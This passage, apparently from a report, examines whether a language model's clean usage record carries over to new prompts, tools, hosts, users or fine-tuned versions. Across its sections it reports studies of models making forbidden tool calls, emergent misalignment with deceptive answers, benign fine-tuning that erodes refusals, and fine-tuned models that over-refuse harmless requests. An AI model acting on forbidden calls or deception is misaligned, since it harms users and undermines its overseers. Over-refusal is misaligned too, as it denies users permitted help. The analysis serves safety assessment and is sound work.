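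That rate is specific to the example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem and consider no more than 1,000 old scenarios. The benefit of further winter driving also levels off, at a point that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Most importantly, they change only the vehicle's environment, and leave software updates and other changes to the system for future work. Their result is thus relevant to a company that offers exactly the same product to easier customers, but it doesn't show how much an old record should count towards a fine-tuned model or a successor.

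Salako and colleagues found in 2021 that a very long old record can even reduce the confidence that the method guarantees. In one set of examples, the assessor is 95% confident in the improvement and wants to show that the new system fails less than once in 100 million uses. Failure-free use of the old system raises her confidence in the new one up to about 500 million uses, after which each additional failure-free use lowers it.

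This happens because a huge clean record suggests that the old system was far better than anyone had assumed, and it is harder to match an excellent system than an average one. The assessor gave a single figure for her confidence in the improvement and didn't say whether it would still apply if the old system turned out to be excellent. In the worst case, therefore, all her doubt falls on the possibility that the old system was excellent.

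The effect can begin early. When applied to the three beliefs in the winter and summer example, the 2021 formula gives the greatest benefit at about 2,200 old scenarios. With a million scenarios, the guaranteed confidence would be almost zero. A retailer with a million clean conversations would find this result absurd and would have good reason to state its belief more carefully.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, describe a condition they call unconditional improvement, in which the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one doesn't depend on the old system's true failure probability. Under this condition, favourable evidence about the old system never lowers confidence in the new one. But before the new system is tested, even an endless clean record for the old one can't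 raise the assessor's confidence in the new system above her confidence that it is no worse than the old.

An old record can roughly halve the testing a new system needs. If the starting beliefs are the same but the 90% confidence is unconditional and the old record is unlimited, the 2022 formula requires about 830 clean uses of the new system for the assessor to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses. With no old record, she would need about 1,730. Under these assumptions, further use of the old system could not reduce the new testing below 830 uses.

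Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think the condition is reasonable when engineers take an existing design, fix its known weaknesses and show by analysis that the result is safer. A product with one extra filter looks like this case. They think the condition is not reasonable when the two systems were developed independently, even if the newer one came from a process that usually gives better results, because the older system may have been unusually good. A newly pretrained successor looks more like this case.

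### Learning from many earlier systems

The discussion so far has assumed a single old product. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) examines what an assessor can learn from several systems made in the same way. It assumes that a development process produces systems of varying quality, so the records of earlier systems are evidence about the process and therefore about the next system. "Perfection" means that the system will never fail. No language model could meet that standard, so the paper's figures don't carry over to language models, but the way it accumulates evidence across systems is still instructive.

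In a simplified example, the assessor wants to claim that the process produces a fault-free system at least 90% of the time, and starts with a 5% doubt that it does. Faulty systems fail once in 1,000 uses. If ten earlier systems have each had 10,000 uses without failure, her doubt falls to about 2%, and it is still about 2% if each has had a million. With fifty systems and 10,000 failure-free uses each, it falls to 0.05%. The fifty systems are much better evidence about the process than the ten heavily used ones, even though they have 500,000 uses in total rather than ten million.

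More use per system does matter if faults are rare enough to stay hidden. If faulty systems fail only once in a million uses, fifty systems with 10,000 clean uses each barely reduce the doubt, while fifty with a million each reduce it to 0.3%. But once each record is long enough to show whether a system has a fault, only more systems add information.

Zhao and colleagues also found that if an assessor states only a single figure for her confidence in the process, then in the worst case she learns nothing from the evidence. In a more general version of the model, clean records from ten earlier systems raised her doubt from 5% to 5.7%, because in the worst case they came from a process that makes reliable but slightly faulty systems. Good evidence reduced her doubt only after she stated several more beliefs, and even then only for some values.

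The earlier systems must also be similar. According to Zhao and colleagues, the most convincing case is a product line from one company, built with the same methods by the same team on similar budgets and deadlines. The argument is weaker if the next system is systematically different, if the earlier systems are chosen selectively, or if some of their failure reports can't be trusted. A developer of foundation models has released only a few generations and usually changes the data, scale and training methods between them. By this standard, it has only a few dissimilar systems to count, even if each has been used in many conversations.

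Zhao and colleagues suggest another use of their model that suits foundation models better. One product may run in many environments, as when many industrial plants install the same safety component, and each environment then counts as a separate piece of evidence. Similarly, the clean records of 200 different products built on one model would give the pharmacy company more evidence than one retailer's record of the same total length. The company would have to show that its own product is typical of the group, which is hard if the others sell shoes or summarise meetings. It would also need the records of withdrawn products, which are the least likely to be available.

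### What could justify a value of c for a pretrained model?

All of the no-worse-than calculations depend on c, and the lack of an established way to measure it is a serious problem. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no case where anyone has put a number on this belief, and that they chose the figures in their examples arbitrarily. In the winter and summer example, the lower share of difficult scenarios in summer is a reason to think summer is safer, but no calculation leads from 14% and 9% to a confidence of 90%.

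The pharmacy's customers ask far more of the questions that the model gets wrong, so the new use is almost certainly worse. This puts c close to zero and the bound close to 1, so the company gains nothing from a no-worse-than claim. It would do better to reweight the record, which at least gives it the 0.6% figure.

The case for a high c is strongest when the change adds a filter or a second checker. Salako and colleagues describe an added safety monitor that can only prevent failures, so the new system fails only on some of the inputs where the old one failed. A filter that can only withhold harmful answers comes close to this, but a customer who gets no answer may rephrase the question, and the conversation then continues in a way it never did before.

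Fine-tuning resembles a bug fix, since a developer usually does it to improve something. Littlewood and colleagues suggest c = 0.5 as a cautious value for bug fixes, reasoning that programmers make software better more often than they make it worse. It isn't obvious that this holds for fine-tuning. The developer can check the behaviour it wanted to improve, but the claim that the new model is no worse covers every kind of failure that counts, including kinds nobody has thought of. If the developer is independently 95% confident that the new model is no worse on each of ten kinds of failure, it can be only about 60% confident about all ten.

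For a successor model, the natural evidence is how often the developer's past updates lowered the failure rate in real use or left it unchanged. If 18 of 20 comparable updates did so, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for track records would give c = 19/22, or about 86%. This requires accurate rates for the particular kind of failure in question before and after each update, and few developers are likely to have 20 comparable updates. Measurements of successive models can supply part of this evidence.

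Evidence about how a developer built the model might also help. Zhao and colleagues propose basing the assessor's starting beliefs on how developers constructed, trained and verified a neural network. But their framework is for classifiers that don't change in operation. None of the researchers discussed here give a value of c for a pretrained language model.

Salako and colleagues call choosing whichever form of the claim gives the best result "an unethical and dangerous practice". It is safer to repeat the calculation with several values of c and see how much the conclusion depends on it. With pA = 0.0001 and no new tests, the bound is 0.10 if c is 0.9 and 0.50 if c is 0.5. After 1,000 clean tests of the new product, the two bounds are about 0.00014 and 0.0004. A company that struggles to defend a c of 0.9 may therefore benefit more from running another thousand representative conversations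 than from arguing about the value of c.

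## Does the record hold when the same weights go into a different product?

The retailer's record describes a whole product, so a no-worse-than claim can be hard to defend even when the new product uses the same weights. Researchers have run experiments that keep the weights fixed and change something else, and in several of them the failure rate at least tripled.

### New instructions

Most products begin each conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company writes and the user normally doesn't see. The instructions cover what the model's job is, what it should refuse and when it should look something up. The retailer might instruct the assistant to send every medical question to a pharmacist, while the pharmacy would have to instruct it to answer.

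Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how much a few sentences of instructions can change a model's behaviour. They gave six models simulated tools for jobs such as searching clinical records or managing passwords, then asked them to do things the job's rules forbade. Each model ran with three system prompts that differed only at the end. One added nothing, another told the model to check that each action was authorised, and the third told it to call the relevant tools before answering. The table gives the share of runs in which a model made no forbidden tool call. Each figure is based on about 750 runs.

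| Model | Nothing added | Check authorisation | Call tools first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude made a forbidden call in about 5% of runs with its best prompt and 26% with its worst, a fivefold increase. GPT-5.2's rate roughly tripled, from 27% to 84%. Cartagena and Teixeira compare the differences in percentage points, and take Claude's narrow range of 21 points as a sign that its safety comes largely from training and GPT-5.2's range of 57 as a sign that its safety depends on the prompt. But a company that wants to apply an old failure rate to a new product needs to know the ratio, and by that measure Claude's old rate would have been more misleading than GPT-5.2's.

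Changing a model's instructions can also shift its behavior in an unexpected direction. When told to use their tools more, five of the models made more forbidden calls, as one might expect. DeepSeek V3.2 instead made fewer calls of every kind, and the share of its runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira can't explain why. So a company that edits its instructions can't be sure its product will behave no worse than before, even when the edit looks certain to help.

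These failure rates are much higher than a normal product would have, because the requests were improper and many were designed to get around a model's refusals. In most of the six fields, any use of a data tool counted as a failure. The prompts also affected how models handled legitimate requests. In nearly 3,900 runs with these requests, the models made a forbidden call about 2% of the time with either of the first two prompts and 7.7% of the time with the prompt that told them to call tools first. DeepSeek made well over half of these calls.

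### Tools that let the model act

A model that only writes text does harm only if somebody reads the text and acts on it. When a company connects the model to tools, its output can change a patient's record or place an order before anyone reads it. A chat product's record contains no such actions, so it has no data on them to reweight. The company might still hope that a model which refuses an improper request in chat will also refuse to carry it out when it has tools.

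In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five openly published models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to the models as plain chat and again with tools available. A program then checked the models' tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or skipping a required approval.

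In chat, Llama 3.1 70B refused 76% of the harmful requests and Qwen3 14B refused 75%. When given tools, Llama made an unsafe tool call on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Qwen did so on 52%. Command R 7B had refused fewer requests in chat than either model, but it made an unsafe tool call on only 10% of those it had refused. A company choosing between these models by their chat records would not have seen this difference.

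Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of the requests, so that the versions with tools mentioned the tools. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools. This matters less to a company that is moving from chat to tools, because its users' wording would change too. More serious limits are that the models were fairly small and that the experiment ended with the tool call, which nobody executed.

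A low rate of unsafe calls may also mean only that a model rarely uses its tools. Command R called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used a tool on only 40% of legitimate requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same pattern in larger models. With nothing added to the prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, which accounts for most of its lead. In runs with at least one tool call, none of the six models avoided forbidden calls more than 24% of the time. A company that gets such a model to use its tools more often, to make the product useful, may lose the behaviour that kept the old record clean.

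Tools also make chat logs less reliable as a record of failures. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to call tools first, it refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but it had already made the forbidden call in 211 of them. A reviewer who read only the replies would have missed those 211 failures.

### Permissions and filters

A company can limit what a tool call is able to do. Cartagena and Teixeira repeated their runs with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. No model's rate changed by more than 4.5 percentage points, although the experiment could have missed a true change of up to about 10. But the attempts did less harm. With nothing added to the prompt, the share of runs in which a model both made a forbidden call and revealed personal information in its reply fell by 6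 to 31 points for all six models.

The old product's record of harm therefore depends on the filter as well as the model, and a filter hides the model's failures just as incomplete reporting does. If the retailer's filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful answers before a customer sees them, its million clean conversations show only that the model writes a harmful answer in at most 3 of every 10,000. The record supports no lower limit for a product that uses the same model without a filter. The filter's log would be more informative than this calculation because it records the harmful answers that the filter caught. A company that asks for an old product's record should ask for the blocked answers as well as the complaints.

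### Different users

New users ask about different subjects, and a company can reweight the record by subject to account for that. They may also describe the same problem less clearly or misunderstand a correct answer. Reweighting doesn't correct for these differences, because two people can ask about the same illness and leave with different conclusions.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with people using the same models. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them which conditions might be responsible and how urgently to seek care. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their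 own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had odds of naming a relevant condition about 1.8 times as high as those users. The models alone were right about how urgently to seek care 56.3% of the time, while their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot.

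The transcripts show two problems. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more later in only seven of those. Second, many users left a relevant condition out of their answer even when the model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking the correct ones.

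Chat logs can therefore overstate how reliable an assistant is for its users. A reviewer would have found a relevant condition in about two-thirds of these conversations, but only about a third of users ended up naming one. Pharmacists know which details to give and can recognise a bad suggestion, so a clean record among them would be weak evidence about the same assistant when their customers use it.

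Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but the scenarios that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for real people. So we can't safely assume that tests with simulated users predict how well a new group of people will do with a product.

The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. The experiment ran between August and October 2024 with models that developers have since replaced, and newer models might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results for real users or only widen the gap between scores and results.

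### Another language or country

A company can also launch in a new language without changing the weights. If the model learned from much less Polish text than English, it may know less about medicines sold in Poland. A filter tuned on English may also miss harmful answers in Polish. The old record would probably contain little evidence about either problem. If 50 of the retailer's million conversations were in Polish and none had a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for Polish conversations would be about 6%.

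The size of language's effect is hard to estimate from the experiments described here. Bean and colleagues accepted only English speakers, and neither Gupta and colleagues nor Cartagena and Teixeira compared languages.

The country can matter even when the language stays the same. One British participant in the medical experiment received part of an American phone number and then advice to call "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. This is only one conversation, but the error could go unnoticed for years in a product with only Australian users.

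### Another host

A host can change a model's answers without changing the model's name. For example, it can store the weights less precisely to save memory (quantisation) or use different settings for the software that picks each word. Quantisation changes the weights, but the customer still buys what is supposed to be the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked whether companies selling access to Meta's Llama models were serving the weights Meta had released. In the summer of 2024 they sent prompts to 31 services run by nine companies and collected about ten answers per prompt. They also ran Meta's weights themselves on the same prompts to get reference answers. If a service is running the same model, its answers should differ from the reference answers no more than the reference answers differ from one another. Eleven of the 31 services failed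 this test. The answers from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the reference answers about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different developer's model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any changes that could affect the answers.

The test detects a difference, which isn't necessarily a change for the worse. On programming problems, services whose answers differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together AI had no advance knowledge of the results. The companies have had two years to change their services, so the results show what a change of host can do but not which hosts are faithful now. A company can check for itself, since each audit cost less than a dollar.

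Developers can also have problems when they host their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made its answers worse in August and early September of that year. The best documented one sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The peak for the same model was 0.18% on Amazon's platform, and the figure stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

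These percentages count misdirected requests, not all of which would have produced a bad answer. Still, a company that used Sonnet 4 through Google could have seen few problems in August and concluded that the model was reliable, while customers who got it directly from Anthropic were complaining. The failures also clustered, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. The usual bound for a clean record is therefore unreliable here, because it assumes that failures are independent.

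Another of the faults, a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, had been present for months. It could exclude the most probable next word from the candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide this bug too. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Like the protective circuits on the Therac-20, the workaround had kept a fault out of the record without anyone knowing.

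Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations that had gone wrong. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent. A company with fewer users might not have received enough complaints to notice a pattern.

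### Is safety a property of the model?

Some researchers would expect these results. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, we can't ask whether an AI model is safe until we specify where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

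This argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that studying models makes sense when the risk is people relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice, which would seem to include the pharmacy assistant. But the experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor conceded too much, because anyone who had studied only the models would have seen a 95% success rate and missed most of the failures.

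Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it makes sense to put some safeguards in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. This is a reasonable claim about where developers should intervene. But to carry evidence from one product to another, a company needs the stronger claim that safeguards the developer put into the weights will keep working when the surroundings change.

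Some evidence supports this stronger claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest forbidden calls of the six models under all three of Cartagena and Teixeira's prompts, so something about the model persisted when the instructions changed. The rest of the ranking was less stable, with DeepSeek V3.2 coming last under two of the prompts and second under the other.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a persistent tendency inside the models. They found a pattern in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. In three of the five models, much the same pattern was present when tools were available, but it was weaker. In all five, unsafe tool calls were more likely when the pattern was weak. This suggests that some of what a model learns about refusing in chat carries over to tool use, but more weakly.

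It is only part of the explanation, though. When the researchers restored the pattern to its strength in chat, this eliminated 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models and 90% in the fifth. In most of those cases the model stopped calling a tool, and most of the calls the models still made were unsafe.

### Which parts of a record belong to the weights?

A model's knowledge seems to depend mainly on its weights. The models in the medical experiment could identify the relevant conditions, whether or not members of the public got the answer from them. Specific errors also seem to come mainly from the weights. If the retailer's logs show that the model confuses two similarly named medicines when a customer asks clearly, the pharmacy should expect the same confusion once it has ruled out a fault at the host. Changing the instructions or adding a drug database might prevent the error,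 but the pharmacy would have to show that it does.

How often a model refuses or uses a tool depends on both the weights and the instructions, so the pharmacy can use the retailer's figures only if it also keeps the retailer's instructions and tools. The number of harmful answers that reached customers also depends on the retailer's filters. What customers did with those answers depends on who the customers were. A run of odd or garbled replies may be due more to the hosting service than to the model.

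A clean record describes how often something went wrong, so most of it applies only to the retailer's product. The pharmacy can use more of the record if the retailer kept the model's unfiltered answers, along with the instructions and host in use at the time. If the retailer kept only what its customers saw, the pharmacy can't tell whether the model never wrote a harmful answer or the filter caught every one.

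## What does fine-tuning do to evidence gathered on the original model?

The pharmacy company may want to fine-tune the model on answers its own pharmacists wrote. After that, even a complete log of the original model's unfiltered answers comes from weights the company no longer uses. The log would still be informative if the training changed only what the company meant to change. In experiments since 2020, however, training has often changed other behaviour too, and the size and direction of those changes are hard to predict.

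### One recipe, many models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the same pretrained model, Google's BERT, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same training data and differed only in random details such as the order of the examples. The 100 resulting models had very similar scores on the task's ordinary test.

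McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that a model relying on shared words would get wrong. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. Some models got many of these pairs right, while others got almost none right.

A company that chose among these models by their ordinary scores would not have known which kind it was getting. A company that repeats its own training has the same problem. If the pharmacy retrains its assistant every month to include new answers, June's record is evidence about July's model only to the extent that the two training runs happened to produce similar models.

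### How training on one task affects another

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data were harmless. The title of their paper is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* ("Aligned" here means that the developer has trained the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.)

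A little calculus explains how this can happen. For a question x, the loss L(x) measures how far the model is from giving the desired answer. One training step on x changes the weights by −η∇L(x), where η is a small step size and ∇L(x), the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss on some other question y then changes by about

change in L(y) ≈ −η × ∇L(y) · ∇L(x)

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on x also improves the answer to y, and if it is negative, the answer gets worse. To a first approximation, the answer stays the same only if the product is zero. A programmer can put two features of an ordinary program in separate functions, but a language model uses the same weights for every question, so there is no reason for the product to be exactly zero. The formula also covers only one small training step, and training usually takes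 hundreds or thousands of steps.

Fine-tuning may weaken refusals especially easily. Shang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) that developers usually train models to refuse after pretraining, with a comparatively small dataset and modest changes to the weights. Later training on something unrelated, such as mathematics, can then overwrite the refusals while improving the model at that task.

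Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied which harmless training data weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and had a language model score the replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Training on ordinary harmless questions and answers left average scores between 1.0 and 1.7, close to where the models had started. A second data set, equally harmless, paired requests that the original model was inclined to refuse with helpful answers. Training on it raised the scores to between 1.9 and 2.8, although a content filter had flagged none of the examples. Training on openly harmful data produced scores between 3.2 and 4.7.

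Their explanation is that the model learns to answer requests it would have refused, and sometimes does the same with harmful requests that were not in the training data. In a controlled comparison that kept the target answers the same, the damage was greater when the original model was more likely to refuse the training requests. That comparison used only one training run per condition, so it can't show how much the result would vary between runs.

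A pharmacy could easily create such data by accident. Suppose the original model is overcautious and won't discuss the maximum dose of a sedative, and fine-tuning on pharmacists' answers trains it to respond. Every example would be correct and responsible, but the model might also become more willing to help someone who intends harm. Wang and colleagues did not test medical data, so the company would have to check whether this happens.

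The change might not show up in ordinary use. One of the weakened models refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless questions, compared with 3.0% before training. Inspecting the weights would not have helped much either. Early in training, the two kinds of harmless data changed the weights in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 in the matrices the researchers compared (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between changes from the more damaging kind and changes from openly harmful data was only 0.14 to 0.30.

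Narrow training can also affect behaviour far from the task. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave some hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The effect therefore seems to have depended more on what the examples implied about how to treat users than on the code itself. It varied a lot between models, and a company with well-meant training data has less reason to expect it. Still, an evaluator who tested only programming would have missed it.

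### Changing every weight or adding a few

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. This takes a lot of memory and computing time, so many companies use parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The most popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found it in about 96% of the nearly 50,000 add-ons they examined on Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

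A model stores its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, so together they contain 32,768 weights, or 0.2% as many. The model uses W + BA for every question, whether it is about medicines or shoes, so the small number of weights in B and A doesn't mean that its behaviour changes only slightly or on only a few questions.

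Another method, IA³, multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned factors. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning don't change the model's weights. They add learned numbers before the user's text, and these numbers act like an instruction that people can't read.

Taraghi and colleagues compared these four methods. They made 264 fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, using conversations that other researchers had cleaned. They discarded 29 versions that produced errors or had become much worse at conversation, and tested the rest on 330 harmful requests compiled by Qi and colleagues. They used an automated classifier to assess the replies and found that the share of safe ones fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

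The average combines quite different results. LoRA and IA³ usually preserved safety or improved it slightly, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning more often reduced it. P-Tuning lowered the average score in all 11 categories of harmful request. The original model mattered as well:

| Original model | Safe replies before fine-tuning | Typical effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | Little change |
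| Gemma 7B | 92% | Significant decline |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | Slight improvement |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | Large changes in both directions |

Llama and Gemma had almost the same score before fine-tuning, but only Gemma's score fell significantly afterward. A good result for the original model therefore doesn't show that a fine-tuned version will do as well.

An average change near zero also doesn't justify much confidence in a no-worse-than claim. We would expect that average if about half the versions had improved and half had got worse. A company that knew nothing else about its own version would then have to set c, its confidence that the new model is no worse, at about 0.5, the same cautious value as for a bug fix. Taraghi and colleagues also averaged three training runs for each setting, but a company sells the result of one run, which could be better or worse than the average.

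The largest average falls were in child abuse content and adult content, two categories in which the original models had done especially well. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a model that starts at 100% can't improve. But a company that relies on a clean record is in the same position, since that record can only stay the same or get worse.

Stable refusals don't guarantee that other behaviour is stable. Taraghi and colleagues also gave the models 15,876 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. For some of them, the right answer is "unknown" because the question gives too little information. Fine-tuning barely affected Llama's refusals, but a quarter of its fine-tuned versions lost at least 30 percentage points of accuracy on those questions, from a starting point of 57%. A test of refusals would not reveal that a pharmacy assistant had become that much more likely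 to guess when it lacked information.

Another 96 versions, fine-tuned on programming examples, gave significantly fewer safe replies than the original models. They did not differ significantly in safety from comparable versions trained on conversations.

### More harmful answers or unreliable judges?

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, found a more consistent decline in safety when they fine-tuned five models on each of four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. The average share of harmful replies to harmful requests rose from 32% to 40%, and the share rose in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and task. If we count the other three as successes, Littlewood and Strigini's track-record rule gives a confidence of 4/22, or about 18%, that the next such fine-tuned model will be no worse than its original. The 20 results are not independent, because they come from only five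 original models, but they don't support a high value of c.

These measurements may be unreliable, though. All four tasks require very short answers, and Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that training on such tasks can cause an automated judge to make mistakes. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on several tasks, then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. One task was a set of multiple-choice science questions that the model had to answer with a single letter. After training on this task, the share of replies that the judge classified as harmful rose from 27% to 49% for one model with 4 billion weights, and from 7% to 36% for another with 8 billion.

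The researchers read some of the replies and found that the models had often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. The judge classified many of these letters as unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone cause harm, so the judge had wrongly counted a lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety. The same error may account for some of the rise in the *SafeGene* experiments.

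For one of the models, Wang and colleagues had a second judge, another language model, check a sample of 2,400 replies at each stage. It counted 56 harmful replies (2.3%) before fine-tuning and 80 (3.3%) after, while the first judge's figures were 32% and 43%. Harmful replies became about 1.4 times as common according to both judges, but the first judge's rates were more than ten times as high as the second's. A company could perhaps use either judge to compare two models, but not to estimate a failure probability.

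In other cases, even the direction of change depends on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 8B on school mathematics and found that it became safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. One of their judges looked for harmful content and another for compliance with the request, and for the smallest model the two measures often moved in opposite directions. The share of harmful responses also changed during training, generally rising over the first one or two passes through the data and falling later. For both 8-billion-weight models, it usually ended close to where it had started.

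These experiments all used models that researchers had fine-tuned for the purpose. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) instead examined models that other people had modified and published. It compared eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B with the instruction-trained originals on 15 public tests, judged by a majority vote of three language models.

The Llama group scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. But this group includes the pretrained model, which predates the developer's instruction training and so isn't a product of later fine-tuning. The other seven models lost an average of about 3.1 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 6.

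The fine-tuned Qwen models scored no lower on safety than the original on average, but they refused far more harmless requests. In tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the original answered 46% of the harmless requests, while the fine-tuned models answered 26% on average. One of them gained 18 points on safety and lost 30 on harmless requests, so it had probably just become more likely to refuse any request. A company that counted only harmful answers would record this as an improvement, even though the assistant had become less helpful to its customers.

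We can't use these averages to estimate what happens to a typical modified model. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had weakened their safety. The scores are also noisy, as all three judges agreed on only 22% of replies. One Llama model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, less than some models with ordinary purposes. The removal may not have worked well, or the judges may have been unable to detect it.

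Han and Takahashi also looked for a way to avoid all this testing. They measured how far fine-tuning had rotated each model's internal direction associated with refusing. The amount of rotation had little relation to the overall loss. In the Qwen model with the largest loss, a programming assistant, the direction had hardly rotated.

### Can a company preserve or restore the original behaviour?

Several methods for protecting a model's safety during fine-tuning, or repairing it afterwards, reduce the measured damage. But they don't work reliably enough to conclude that the original model's record applies to the fine-tuned model.

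SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, compares a model's weights before and after the developer's own alignment training. The difference shows the directions in which that training moved the model. If a company's LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects the update back onto them. The table compares the most accurate version of each model with and without this correction, for a selection of the tasks:

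| Model and training task | Accuracy, ordinary LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, ordinary LoRA | Harmful replies, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68% | 68% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74% | 70% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 73% | 79% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 78% | 76% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

Across all 16 combinations of model and task, SafeLoRA lowered the harmful share in 11 and raised it in five, although two of these changes were negligible. If a company chose the safest SafeLoRA version instead of the most accurate one, the share would be lower in 15 of the 16. But this could greatly reduce accuracy. Llama 8B's accuracy in mathematics would fall from 68% to 50%. The comparison is also biased in SafeLoRA's favor, because the researchers picked these versions for their low harmful scores and the ordinary ones for accuracy.

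*SafeGene* repairs a model's safety after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues first weakened the safety of a copy of the original model, then trained an add-on that made the copy behave like the original. They attached this add-on to the fine-tuned models and used a few examples to adjust its strength in each layer. Harmful replies fell from 40% to 28% on average, below the original model's 32%, and accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. The improvement was much larger when measured by the second judge, with harmful replies falling from 80 to 11 in the model it checked. The add-on works only for models with a compatible structure, and the tests covered only single text questions, not long conversations or tool use.

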